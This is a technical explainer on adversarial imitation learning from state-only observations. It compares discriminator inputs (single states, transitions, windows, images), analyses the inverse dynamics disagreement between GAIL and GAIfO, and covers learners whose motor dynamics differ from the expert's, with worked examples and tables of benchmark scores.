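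Part of the improvement came from a separate change they called self-exploration. They switched off the imitation reward in a growing share of episodes as the learner succeeded more often, and signalled to the policy which episodes these were. This let the learner find routes that suited its own moves, and it sometimes outperformed the expert. Consecutive pairs still failed with self-exploration, because the learner almost never succeeded and so was almost never given an episode without the imitation reward.

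Single states also worked well for agents with different moves once self-exploration was on, but they needed more data. When the agent could see the full map, single states did clearly worse than the alternatives if there were only 10,000 expert recordings, but nearly caught up with unlimited recordings. This was probably due to overfitting. Each episode had a new random map, so a discriminator that receives the full map can memorise the expert's maps without using the agent's behaviour. Żołna and colleagues suspected that this is easier with one state than with a random pair.

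The advantage of random gaps was smaller in other experiments. Without the goal reward, every method did worse and the differences between them narrowed. In a three-dimensional maze built on the video game Doom, the choice of input made no significant difference once self-exploration was on. But the agents in the maze shared some of their controls, so consecutive pairs were less likely to fail. Random gaps look most useful when the learner can't reproduce the expert's individual steps at all.

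### Longer windows

In theory, pairs are enough if the recorded state is complete and the expert's choice depends only on the current state. The transition occupancy gives the probability of each next state from every state the expert visits. Together with the starting states, these probabilities determine the probability of every longer sequence, so a longer window adds no information.

Longer windows help when the recording omits part of the state. Suppose a guard paces from end to end of a corridor of five cells and the recording shows only the guard's position. A learner that moves either way with equal probability at each inner cell produces the same pairs in the same proportions in the long run, so the divergence is 0. With windows of three positions, the divergence rises to 0.16 because the learner sometimes turns round mid-corridor and the guard never does. Adding the direction of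 travel to the state would also solve the problem.

A policy that receives only the current position can't pace like the guard, whatever the discriminator sees, because its input doesn't show which way it was moving. If the discriminator is given more past states, the policy has to be given more too. Otherwise the reward depends on states the policy has no record of, and it is harder for reinforcement learning to credit the right action.

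*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) ran into this problem with a non-adversarial reward that depends on the order of earlier states, and solved it by telling the policy how far through the episode it was. The paper also compares the learner's video with the expert's by averaging the distance between frames over a window of three, a length that had worked best in earlier research. A short window smooths out noise in the image comparison, but a longer one can hurt when the two videos run at very different speeds, because the later frames in the window no longer correspond.

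### From states to images

Video is the most common type of recording that omits part of the state. A single frame doesn't show speed, so Torabi and colleagues gave their image discriminator three consecutive frames. Three is the fewest that can represent a transition, because the first two give the position and speed before the action and the last two give them afterwards. This works only if nothing important is hidden from the camera.

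Images are harder to learn from even when they contain all the necessary information. A robot's state may have a dozen or so numbers, while a small image has thousands of pixels, and the discriminator has to learn which ones matter. In the experiments of *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024), GAIL did poorly from images even on the simplest task, swinging up a pole on a cart. GAIL did no better than a random policy on a task where a one-legged robot has to stand.

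One solution is to turn the images back into states before the discriminator receives them. Karnan, Torabi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer*, called their version VGAIfO-SO. The expert provides only video, but the learner has joint sensors as well as a camera, so it can collect images of itself labelled with its true state. Each round of training has four steps:

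1. The learner acts and records its images and joint readings together.
2. A convolutional network, the state observer, learns to predict the joint readings from three consecutive frames.
3. With the observer fixed, the discriminator trains on pairs of *predicted* states for both expert and learner.
4. The policy, which uses the true joint readings, trains on the discriminator's reward.

Giving the discriminator predicted states for the learner worked better than giving it the true ones, probably because predictions contain errors that sensor readings don't. With true states, the discriminator could have told the learner from the expert by those errors alone.

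The observer trains only on the learner, which at first looks nothing like the expert. The observer's errors on the expert's video were large early on and fell as training continued. Karnan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with two million time steps each. On all six, it beat an earlier version whose discriminator worked directly on images. On Hopper and two pendulum tasks, it came close to GAIfO given the expert's true states, but a gap remained on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. These two and a swimming task needed 20 passes of observer training per round, while the other three needed one. The method requires a state that covers everything relevant to the task, so to imitate someone moving a cup, the learner would also need to measure the cup's position during training.

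PatchAIL, from 2023, keeps the images but changes the discriminator's output. A discriminator that gives one probability for a whole image may base it on only a small region. PatchAIL's discriminator gives a separate probability for each of 39 × 39 overlapping patches, each 22 pixels wide, and averages the resulting rewards. A wrong foot position then lowers the scores of only the patches around the foot. On a task where a simulated finger has to spin an object, PatchAIL scored 875 after a million steps, compared with 110 for a discriminator that judged the whole image and 976 for the expert. On a running task, the whole-image version did better, scoring 791 to PatchAIL's 654.

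Patch size also affected PatchAIL: rewarding each pixel separately failed because a pixel contains almost no information about a pose, and patches 50 pixels wide made training very unstable. PatchAIL also learned better from pairs of observations than from single ones, even though each observation was already a stack of three frames. But pairs made almost no difference for a discriminator that used features shared with the learner's own networks.

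*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2023) introduces LAIfO, a method whose discriminator works on learned features. A network compresses a stack of recent frames into a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent state, and the discriminator receives pairs of consecutive latent states $(z, z')$. The feature network trains with the critic, which predicts future reward, and receives no training signal from the discriminator. Training therefore does not favor features merely because they distinguish the learner from the expert. Some circularity remains, because the critic's rewards come from a discriminator that depends on the same features.

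Giammarino and colleagues also proved a bound that supports matching pairs of latent states. If $J$ is a policy's expected total of discounted rewards and the true reward depends only on state transitions, then

$$|J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathrm{TV}\big(\rho_\pi(z,z'),\, \rho_E(z,z')\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.01 allows a difference of at most $2R_{\max}$, which is 1% of the largest difference possible. The bound requires $z$ to contain everything that the past frames reveal about the true state. A stack of frames only approximates this, and training does not check it.

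They compared LAIfO with PatchAIL on 13 simulated tasks, using 100 expert episodes per task. LAIfO had the higher average score on nine of them. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Expert | LAIfO | PatchAIL | LAIfO's training time relative to PatchAIL's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | 640 | 618 | 569 | 0.22 |
| Cheetah Run | 900 | 773 | 695 | 0.46 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 | 800 | 867 | 0.16 |
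| Cartpole Balance | 990 | 878 | 966 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped Walk | 970 | 594 | 263 | – |

The last column compares how long each method took to reach 75% of the expert's score. Neither reached it on the two four-legged tasks. Many of the score differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the difference in speed is the stronger result. LAIfO was faster on all 11 tasks where a comparison was possible, because its discriminator works on a short vector while PatchAIL's works on full images. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* likewise found that PatchAIL nearly doubled GAIL's training time and memory use on the cart-and-pole task.

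### The price of more context

Adding to the discriminator's input can never make the two agents harder to tell apart in principle. A discriminator that receives a pair can ignore the second state and do exactly what a single-state discriminator would do. The divergence can therefore only stay the same or rise as the input grows from one state to two consecutive states and then to three. (Random gaps are an exception because they replace the next state with a different one.)

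The extra information is harmless in theory if the learner has the expert's body and surroundings, since the expert's own policy then brings the divergence to zero whichever input the discriminator sees. With a different body, the learner may be unable to remove some of the added differences, and it loses reward for them whatever it does, as the knight did when it imitated the king. For this reason, methods for experts with different dynamics often match single states, as Burnwal and colleagues note. Images add further differences, such as lighting and background, which *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) tries to make the learner ignore.

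Recent systems still differ in what they show the discriminator. The humanoid walkers of 2026 use pairs of poses. *TAD* (2026), which trains a robot policy on another policy's recorded trajectories without the actions, gives the discriminator features of one observation at a time. The paper acknowledges that these features cannot directly represent how far a task has progressed or how objects relate. Progress hardly matters for a steady gait, but it does in a task like putting a cup on a shelf. A robot lifting the cup and one lowering it pass through many of the same poses, and a discriminator that sees single poses cannot use those to tell the two apart, as on the ring.

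## What is lost when the expert's actions are not seen?

GAIfO's discriminator never receives the expert's actions, whichever states it receives. Suppose for now that the expert and learner have identical bodies and surroundings, so that they share the transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The learner could then repeat everything the expert did, but it may still act differently, because several actions can produce the same transition and the recording doesn't show which one the expert took.

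### An exact formula for the gap

Yang and colleagues compared matching state-action pairs, as GAIL does, with matching transitions, as GAIfO does, and found an exact expression for the difference. Their derivation uses the joint occupancy $\rho(s,a,s')$, which includes the action along with the transition. It factors in two ways:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a,s') = \rho_\pi(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) = \rho_\pi(s,s')\,\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s').$$

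The last factor is the policy's inverse dynamics model, the probability that the agent took action $a$ given that it went from $s$ to $s'$. It depends on the policy as well as on the environment's dynamics. If two buttons have the same effect, the effect alone doesn't show which one an agent pressed, but an agent that nearly always presses the first button probably pressed it this time.

The KL divergence obeys a chain rule. The divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence between their first factors plus the average divergence between their second factors. In the first factorisation, the second factor is $P$ for both agents and contributes nothing, so the joint divergence equals the divergence between state-action occupancies. In the second factorisation, it equals the divergence between transition occupancies plus the average divergence between inverse dynamics models.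 Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi(s,s')}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(a \mid s,s')\big)\Big].$$

This is Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues, who call the last term the *inverse dynamics disagreement*. Because this term is never negative, a learner that matches the expert's state-action pairs also matches its transitions. The converse is true only if the disagreement is zero.

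Suppose the expert presses the first of the two buttons 90% of the time and the learner presses each half the time. Their transitions match perfectly, but the disagreement is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. If the expert never pressed the second button, the disagreement would be infinite.

GAIL and GAIfO minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For that case, Yang and colleagues proved the formula up to an error that vanishes as the learner's transitions come to match the expert's. We can also derive an exact version by letting a fair coin decide whether a sample is drawn from the expert or the learner. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the information the sample gives about the coin, and information has its own chain rule. The gap between the two objectives is therefore the extra information the action gives about the coin once the transition is known. This gap is about 0.10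 in the button example and can never exceed $\ln 2$.

Whether the disagreement does any harm depends on the task. The bound of Giammarino and colleagues for rewards that depend only on transitions has no term for it. If the reward also depends on actions, their bound gains the term

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi(z,z')}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\rho_\pi(a \mid z,z'),\,\rho_E(a \mid z,z')\big)\Big],$$

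where $z$ is again the latent state. Nobody can compute this term without the expert's actions. In the button example the distance inside it is 0.4, which is harmless if both buttons are free to press but not if the second one wastes energy.

### A remedy that adds randomness

Yang and colleagues proposed a method called inverse-dynamics-disagreement minimisation (IDDM). Since the learner can't measure the disagreement, IDDM minimises an upper bound on it. Once the transitions match, the disagreement equals the divergence between state-action occupancies, which splits into two parts:

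$$-\mathcal{H}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\log \rho_E(s,a)\big].$$

The first part is minus the entropy of the learner's own occupancy, which the learner can estimate. The second part involves the expert's actions. Yang and colleagues replaced it with its largest possible value, a constant they could drop from the objective. The remaining part rewards the learner for spreading its states and actions as widely as possible.

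The dropped part was the only one that involved the expert's actions, so IDDM has no more information about those actions than GAIfO does. The constant is also infinite whenever the learner could take an action that the expert never takes, and the bound then places no limit on the disagreement.

The entropy still guards against the worst case when the learner can't tell which button the expert prefers. Pressing both equally often gives a disagreement of 0.51, compared with 0.11 for always pressing the expert's preferred button and 2.30 for always pressing the other.

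In practice, IDDM adds two bonuses to GAIfO's objective, because the entropy of the state-action occupancy is the sum of the policy's entropy and the entropy of the states it visits. The policy's entropy is easy to estimate. For the state entropy, Yang and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the mutual information between $s$ and the pair $(s',a)$, which equals the state entropy if the next state and the action determine the previous state. This condition can fail even when the dynamics are deterministic. For example, a token that moves right and ends up against a wall may have started one square away or already at the wall.

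A learner that matches the expert's transitions also visits each state as often as the expert does. This fixes its state entropy, so the state bonus can't reduce the disagreement any further. If the bonus helps, it probably does so by making the learner explore more during training.

### The gridworld and the simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested the theory in a small maze where the agent can move in four directions and gets 100 points for reaching the goal. The basic version has one action for each direction, and each action deducts 1 point. The other versions add duplicate actions that move the agent in the same way but deduct 5 points. The methods never received these rewards, only recordings of an expert trained on them.

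| Actions per direction | GAIL | GAIfO | IDDM | 13 moves, random choice of duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| 2 | 70 | 56 | 65 | 61 |
| 4 | 69 | 48 | 56 | 48 |
| 11 | 69 | 28 | 49 | 40 |

With one action per direction, a score of 87 corresponds to about 13 moves. The last column shows the expected score of a learner that makes 13 moves but chooses at random among equivalent actions. GAIfO's scores fall in roughly the same way, because its discriminator gives the same reward to the action with the smallest penalty and to its duplicates with larger penalties. The missing actions clearly matter here. GAIL also lost about 17 points as the number of actions grew, so having more actions made the task harder even for a method that uses the expert's actions.

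IDDM did better than GAIfO, which is odd because more randomness can't reveal which action has a low penalty. IDDM may have found shorter routes, since a learner that made 11 moves with random choices would score 67, 56 and 49, almost exactly IDDM's results. The difference may also be due to chance, because the scores varied considerably between runs.

On the simulated robots, the differences were much larger:

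| Task | GAIfO | IDDM | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the disagreement was holding GAIfO back and that IDDM reduced it. But IDDM did as well as GAIL on Hopper while learning from the same recordings as GAIfO, with no extra information about the expert's actions. The recorded states must therefore have been enough to learn the task.

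The HalfCheetah ablation also fits poorly with the paper's explanation. With a small policy bonus and no state bonus, the score was 4,658. Adding the state bonus at its largest weight raised the score to 5,541, although that bonus can't reduce the disagreement of a learner whose transitions match the expert's. Better exploration is the more likely reason. The comparison between GAIL and GAIfO was also uneven, because only GAIL had a policy-entropy bonus.

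The GAIfO baseline may have been weak. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, behavioral cloning from observation scored higher than GAIfO on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, whereas Torabi and colleagues had found GAIfO far ahead on Hopper. Yang and colleagues suggested that the results differed because they used a different physics simulator, MuJoCo, and trained their own experts.

### Does a robot's motion reveal its action?

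Successive states usually contain a lot of information about the action between them, as Żołna and colleagues noted when their discriminator recognised agents by their moves. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argued that for ordinary robots a transition almost completely determines the action. They started from the standard equation of motion,

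$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + G(q) = u.$$

Here $q$ contains the robot's coordinates, such as its joint angles, $\dot q$ their speeds and $\ddot q$ their accelerations. $M$ is the inertia matrix, $C$ accounts for centrifugal and similar forces, $G$ for gravity, and $u$ for the motor torques, which are the action. The argument has three steps:

1. The state contains $q$ and $\dot q$, which fix $M$, $C$ and $G$.
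2. The acceleration hardly changes during a short time step $\Delta t$, so two successive states give $\ddot q \approx (\dot q' - \dot q)/\Delta t$.
3. Everything on the left of the equation is now known, so only one $u$ can satisfy it.

For example, if a single joint with an inertia of 2 kg m² and a gravity torque of 3 N m speeds up by 0.05 rad/s in 0.01 s, its acceleration is 5 rad/s². The motor must therefore have supplied a torque of $2 \times 5 + 3 = 13$ N m.

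If each transition has only one possible action, both inverse dynamics models give that action probability 1, so their disagreement is zero. Yang and colleagues had already proved this as a corollary, but they expected few real tasks to meet its condition. Cheng and colleagues describe this condition as stricter than their own, though both conditions amount to one possible action per transition. They add a reason to think that many robots meet it.

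The argument works well for an arm moving freely, but the equation leaves out contact forces. A robot standing with both feet planted can push them apart weakly or strongly without moving, because friction with the ground cancels the push. The equation also has one torque for each coordinate. The argument still works if the robot has fewer motors than coordinates, because the missing torques are known to be zero, but it fails if there are more motors than coordinates.

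Cheng and colleagues extended their result to physics with a small amount of random noise. A range of actions could then have produced a given transition. If neither policy's probabilities vary much within that range, the two inverse dynamics models are nearly equal. But even small noise can make the range wide. In the joint example, a disturbance of 0.01 rad/s has the same effect as an extra torque of $2 \times 0.01/0.01 = 2$ N m. Shorter time steps widen the range further, even though they improve the approximation in step 2. The extension also fails for policies that always choose the same action in a given state, as the experts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did.

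These experiments compared GAIL and GAIfO on seven MuJoCo tasks, with five training runs each, and showed no meaningful difference. GAIfO's average score was slightly higher on six of the tasks, including Hopper (3,252 against 3,230) and a humanoid with 17 motors (4,897 against 4,765).

Cheng and colleagues attributed the gaps in earlier papers to implementation. Without normalised inputs to the policy and value networks, both methods did much worse, and a large gap opened between their scores on Walker2D. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, also improved both methods. The Walker2D result shows that implementation details can create a gap, but it doesn't prove that they caused the one Yang and colleagues measured.

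### Lost information or failed training?

The two papers have three of the harder tasks in common. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the expert's:

| Task | GAIfO, Yang | GAIL, Yang | GAIfO, Cheng | GAIL, Cheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 46% | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Hopper | 28% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| HalfCheetah | 66% | 105% | 68% | 65% |

On Hopper and the double pendulum, Cheng and colleagues' GAIfO nearly equalled the expert, so the missing actions were no serious obstacle. On HalfCheetah, GAIfO reached only about two thirds of the expert's score in both papers. The gap between GAIfO and GAIL disappeared in the second paper because GAIL also did badly, so that result is weak evidence that the two methods are equivalent.

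The way the tasks are scored gives a better test. If the learner matches the expert's transitions, it gets the same points for its movement, and its score can differ only in the points that depend directly on actions. The standard tasks in OpenAI Gym, which both papers used, subtract a small penalty for the sum of the squared motor commands. Its weight is 0.001 on Hopper, 0.1 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Ant. Commands normally lie between −1 and 1, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the total penalty has a maximum:

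| Task | Motors | Largest penalty for actions | GAIfO's deficit to GAIL in Yang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 3 | 2,229 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 600 | 2,324 |
| Ant | 8 | 4,000 | 6,924 |

On Hopper, the penalty could explain almost none of the deficit. GAIfO's robot must have moved differently from the expert, so training had failed to match the transitions. The same applies to most of the deficit on HalfCheetah, and to much of it on Ant unless the commands went far outside their normal range. Theorem 1 is correct, but it describes what remains after the transitions match, and these learners' transitions did not match the expert's.

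Missing actions may still make training harder. Cheng and colleagues accept that GAIfO is more likely than GAIL to settle on a poor policy, because the learner has to discover which action produces each transition. They did not test on Ant, where GAIfO did worst in Yang and colleagues' experiments and even IDDM scored only about half as much as GAIL.

Orsini and colleagues provide broader evidence from their main experiment, in which they trained over 250,000 agents and randomly varied whether the discriminator received one state, a state and an action, two states, or two states and the action between them. To reduce the influence of poor tuning, they compared the scores reached by the best 5% of settings for each input. Including actions helped on most tasks with demonstrations from a trained agent, but discriminators without actions did almost as well.

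On two tasks with human demonstrations, discriminators did better when they were not given actions. Orsini and colleagues suspected that timing was the reason. The human demonstrations varied in length, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The learner therefore had to make similar movements at a different speed, which takes different actions.

### When transitions determine the policy

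A learner can sometimes recover the expert's policy even if every transition has several possible causes. In state $s$, the expert's recordings show how often each next state follows, which is the mixture $\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. Suppose that the actions' next-state distributions are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the learner produces the same mixture, then

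$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_E(a \mid s)\big)\,P(s' \mid s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

Linear independence means this is possible only if every difference in brackets is zero. The learner's policy therefore matches the expert's in every state the expert visits.

An expert might have two actions that move a token right with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and otherwise left. A single move to the right doesn't reveal which action the expert took, so the condition of one action per transition fails. But if the token moves right 70% of the time and the expert takes the first action with probability $p$, then $0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.7$, so $p$ must be 0.8.

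Noise weakens the learning signal. For a learner that takes each action half the time, the KL divergence from the expert is 0.223 for state-action pairs but only 0.050 for transitions. The difference, 0.173, is the inverse dynamics disagreement. This disagreement disappears when the transitions match exactly, because then $p = 0.8$ for both agents.

The same reasoning strengthens Cheng and colleagues' result for noisy physics. If the next state is $s + a$ plus Gaussian noise, any two different distributions over actions produce different distributions over next states, however large the noise. Matching the expert's state transitions exactly therefore recovers the policy, even a deterministic one.

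A real recording is finite, though, so actions with very similar effects are hard to tell apart. If the two actions moved the token right with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the expected share of moves to the right would be only 0.02 higher for an expert that always took the first action than for one that always took the second. With 1,000 recorded moves, the typical sampling error in that share is about 0.016, so the recording would provide almost no information about $p$.

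It also isn't enough for every action to have a different effect. In the earlier token example, the coin toss has a different effect from a step left or a step right, but its effect is the average of theirs, so the three effects are not linearly independent. Linear independence is impossible when there are more actions than next states, as in the maze, where 44 actions led to at most a handful of squares.

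All of this assumes that the learner can find out what its own actions do, as GAIfO's learner can by trying them. The problem is harder for someone who has only recordings and doesn't know the dynamics. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that one demonstrator's transitions don't in general determine both the action probabilities and the effects of the actions. The expert whose token moves right 70% of the time might be mixing the two actions above or repeating one action that moves right with probability 0.7. The paper's solution is to compare several demonstrators who share the same dynamics but choose actions with different frequencies.

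### Actions that leave no trace

Some differences between actions never appear in the recorded states, even with unlimited data. The most familiar case is a body with more motors than it needs. Yang and colleagues mention robotic hands, in which many different combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

A simple example is a cart with two motors whose forces add. The commands (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) both produce a total force of 1, so the cart moves identically. But the squared effort, a common measure of energy use, is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ for the first pair and $3^2 + (-2)^2 = 13$ for the second, 26 times as much. GAIfO's discriminator gives both pairs the same reward because it receives only the state transitions. GAIL's discriminator also receives the commands, so it can give a higher reward to the pair that the expert used.

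IDDM can make this problem worse. If each motor can supply a force of up to 3 in either direction, the pairs with a total of 1 range from (3, −2) to (−2, 3). The entropy bonus is largest when the learner uses all of them equally. A learner that did so would have an average squared effort of about 4.7, over nine times the minimum, even though its motion matched the expert's perfectly.

Guessing the expert's actions doesn't help either. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) describes OPOLO, which trains an inverse action model alongside the policy and uses it to infer suitable actions for the expert's transitions. Such a model learns from the learner's own experience, so if the learner usually drives the cart with (3, −2), the model will infer that the expert did too. Behavioral cloning from observation has the same limitation.

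Clipping has a similar effect with a single motor. If the motor accepts commands up to 1 and treats anything larger as 1, commands of 1.2 and 5 produce the same motion. Once a policy's commands are well beyond the limit, small changes to them affect neither the motion nor the discriminator's reward, so training on that reward doesn't push them back toward the limit. OpenAI Gym's Ant task calculates its penalty for large commands before clipping, which may explain part of GAIfO's negative score there.

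An action can also affect something the recording omits. A robot hand may have almost the same joint angles whether it holds a metal cup with a force of 5 newtons or 50. A discriminator that receives only joint angles can't distinguish the two grips, although one would crush a paper cup. Recordings often omit motor temperature and battery charge too. The remedy here is to record more of the state, such as the grip force, if the expert's equipment can measure it.

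When effort is the only concern, there is an easier solution. The learner's own commands are known, so a designer can subtract a small multiple of their squared size from the discriminator's reward. With a small enough penalty, the cart's learner would settle close to (0.5, 0.5), the commands that produce the expert's motion with the least effort. But the expert may have used different commands. For example, a person carrying a full cup over rough ground may tense opposing muscles to keep the arm stiff. A recording of a smooth walk wouldn't show the tension, and a robot trained to save effort would carry the cup with a loose arm and spill it when it hit a bump.

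## Why does leaving out actions help when the learner's motors differ?

A record of the expert's actions is useful to the learner if both have the same transition dynamics. When their motors differ, the record is misleading because the same command has a different effect. This dynamics mismatch occurs even between two robots of the same model. Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, a draining battery, a change in floor friction and a heavier load among its causes.

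A simple example shows the problem. The state $s$ is a point's position on a line, the action $a$ is a number, and each step moves the point to $s' = s + g\,a$, where $g$ is the motor's gain. The expert's gain is 1 and the learner's is 0.5. The expert starts at 0, takes action 1 and arrives at 1, and the episode ends.

Suppose the learner currently takes action 1 half the time and action 2 half the time. The best discriminator of each kind gives these rewards, computed as $-\log(1-D^*)$:

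| Learner's action | Where it leads | Reward, state-action discriminator | Reward, transition discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.099 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.099 |

The state-action discriminator sees the expert take action 1 in state 0, which is the pair (0, 1). The learner produces the same pair whenever it takes action 1, even though it travels only half as far. The learner therefore minimizes GAIL's objective by always taking action 1 and stopping at 0.5. To minimize GAIfO's objective, it must always take action 2, which reproduces the expert's motion.

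The contrast is sharper if the learner's motor runs in reverse, with a gain of −1. The state-action discriminator still favours action 1, which now takes the learner to −1, while the transition discriminator favours action −1, which takes the learner to 1, where the expert went.

In longer episodes, GAIL's discriminator gives the learner some useful information too, because its input includes the state. Suppose the expert stays at 1 after arriving there, using action 0. The learner with a gain of 0.5 could take action 2 and then stay, or it could take action 1 twice, arrive one step late and then stay. With a discount of 0.9, the Jensen-Shannon divergences from the expert are:

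| Learner | State-action pairs | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 1 on the first step | 0.069 | 0 |
| Takes action 1 first, reaches 1 on the second step | 0.032 | 0.102 |

GAIL's objective scores the late learner better than the punctual one, because both reach the right place but the late one also copies the expert's first action. The numbers are the same for the reversed motor, where the late learner first moves to −1 and then jumps back to 1 with action −2. GAIL's objective scores this detour better than the direct route.

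Anyone who knew both gains could convert the expert's actions, in this case by doubling them. On a real robot, the conversion may depend on speed, load and temperature, and is often unknown. Sometimes there are no expert commands to convert. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a person who can't operate a robot through motor torques but can push its arm along the right path by hand. With a transition discriminator, the learner needs no conversion because it learns by trial and error which of its own commands produces each transition.

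### When an exact match is possible

Let $P_E$ and $P_L$ be the transition dynamics of the expert and the learner. Averaging over the expert's actions gives the probability of each next state,

$$q_E(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\,P_E(s' \mid s,a),$$

a quantity that Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, also use to compare agents with different dynamics. The learner can match the expert's transition occupancy exactly if two things are true:

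1. In every state $s$ that the expert visits, some mix of the learner's actions $\pi(a \mid s)$ satisfies $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P_L(s' \mid s,a) = q_E(s' \mid s)$ for every $s'$.
2. Both agents start from the same distribution of states.

The proof follows the two agents forward in time. Let $d_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$. The second condition says that $d_0$ is the same for both. If $d_t$ is the same for both at some time $t$, then the learner can only be in states that the expert visits, so the first condition applies and both agents have the same

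$$d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s d_t(s)\,q_E(s' \mid s).$$

By induction, the two agents have the same state distribution at every time. They therefore also have the same probability, $d_t(s)\,q_E(s' \mid s)$, of moving from $s$ to $s'$ at time $t$. Multiplying this probability by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and summing over $t$ gives the transition occupancy, so $\rho_\pi(s,s') = \rho_E(s,s')$.

The converse is true as well. If the occupancies match, dividing $\rho(s,s')$ by $\rho(s)$ gives the same next-state probabilities for both agents, which is the first condition. The second follows because any policy satisfies

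$$\rho(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_s \rho(s,s'),$$

and when everything else in this equation is equal for the two agents, $d_0$ must be too.

On the line, the learner can go from $s$ to any $s'$ with the action $(s'-s)/g$. It can therefore match the expert's transitions exactly with any nonzero gain $g$, as long as nothing limits the size of the action.

Sometimes the learner needs a mix of actions to match the expert. Suppose the expert's unreliable motor moves it one unit right 70% of the time and leaves it in place the other 30%. A learner with a reliable motor can match this by choosing to move right 70% of the time and to stay 30% of the time, but no single action will do. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) uses a stricter condition: each action the expert takes must have a counterpart among the learner's actions with the same effects.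 In *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation*, Song, Mavalankar and colleagues (2020) require a counterpart for every action the expert could take, including those it never uses, but the effects need only be similar. They point out that the matching action may be completely different from the expert's, as with the reversed motor.

When the motors are noisy, the learner can match the expert's transitions exactly only if its own motor is no noisier than the expert's, because no mix of actions can remove extra noise. Suppose that Gaussian noise disturbs each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the expert and 0.06 for the learner. The learner can make up the difference by varying its action at random. With a gain of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.16 in the action adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the motion, and $0.06^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.1^2$. The learner would then be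 shaking on purpose, so an exact match isn't always desirable.

One of Song and colleagues' results fits this. Their method, which uses no discriminator, adapts an existing policy to a changed body by modelling the dynamics. It had the highest final score among the adaptation methods on seven of eight tasks. The exception was a four-legged robot with strong motor noise, on which all the adaptation methods did badly.

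Song and colleagues also proved a bound for inexact matches. If the learner's next-state distribution is on average a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ from the expert's, the distributions of whole trajectories of $H$ steps differ by at most a constant times $H\varepsilon$, plus a term that shrinks as the learner practises. Small errors can therefore add up over a long episode. Total variation also ignores how close two outcomes are, so if the motors have no noise, a learner that lands at 0.999 instead of 1 is at the maximum distance of 1 from the expert. A neural network discriminator usually gives such similar transitions similar scores, so the reward penalises small mismatches less than the total variation distance would imply, at least until the discriminator learns to separate them.

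None of this guarantees that training will find the match. The condition only establishes that a perfect solution exists.

### What the expert and learner must still share

Because the discriminator's input doesn't include actions, the learner and the expert can have entirely different sets of actions. For example, a cart with one motor can imitate a cart with two. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, note that state-only methods need no modification when the action sets differ.

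The states still have to mean the same thing for both agents. On the line, with motors that could otherwise match the expert perfectly, three kinds of mismatch would have these effects:

| Difference | Result of matching the recorded transitions |
|---|---|
| Expert's position in metres, learner's in centimetres | The learner moves 1 cm where the expert moved 1 m |
| Learner's time step half as long | The learner moves at twice the expert's speed |
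| Learner starts at 0.3 | The first transition can't match, but later ones can |

A programmer can easily correct the first two before training by converting the units and resampling the recording, for instance by interpolating a video from 30 frames a second to the 50 steps a second of a robot's controller. Both are also easy to overlook, because the learner can match the numbers perfectly while moving wrongly, so the error doesn't show up in the discriminator's loss. The start matters less in long episodes, since the first transition has a weight of only $1-\gamma$.

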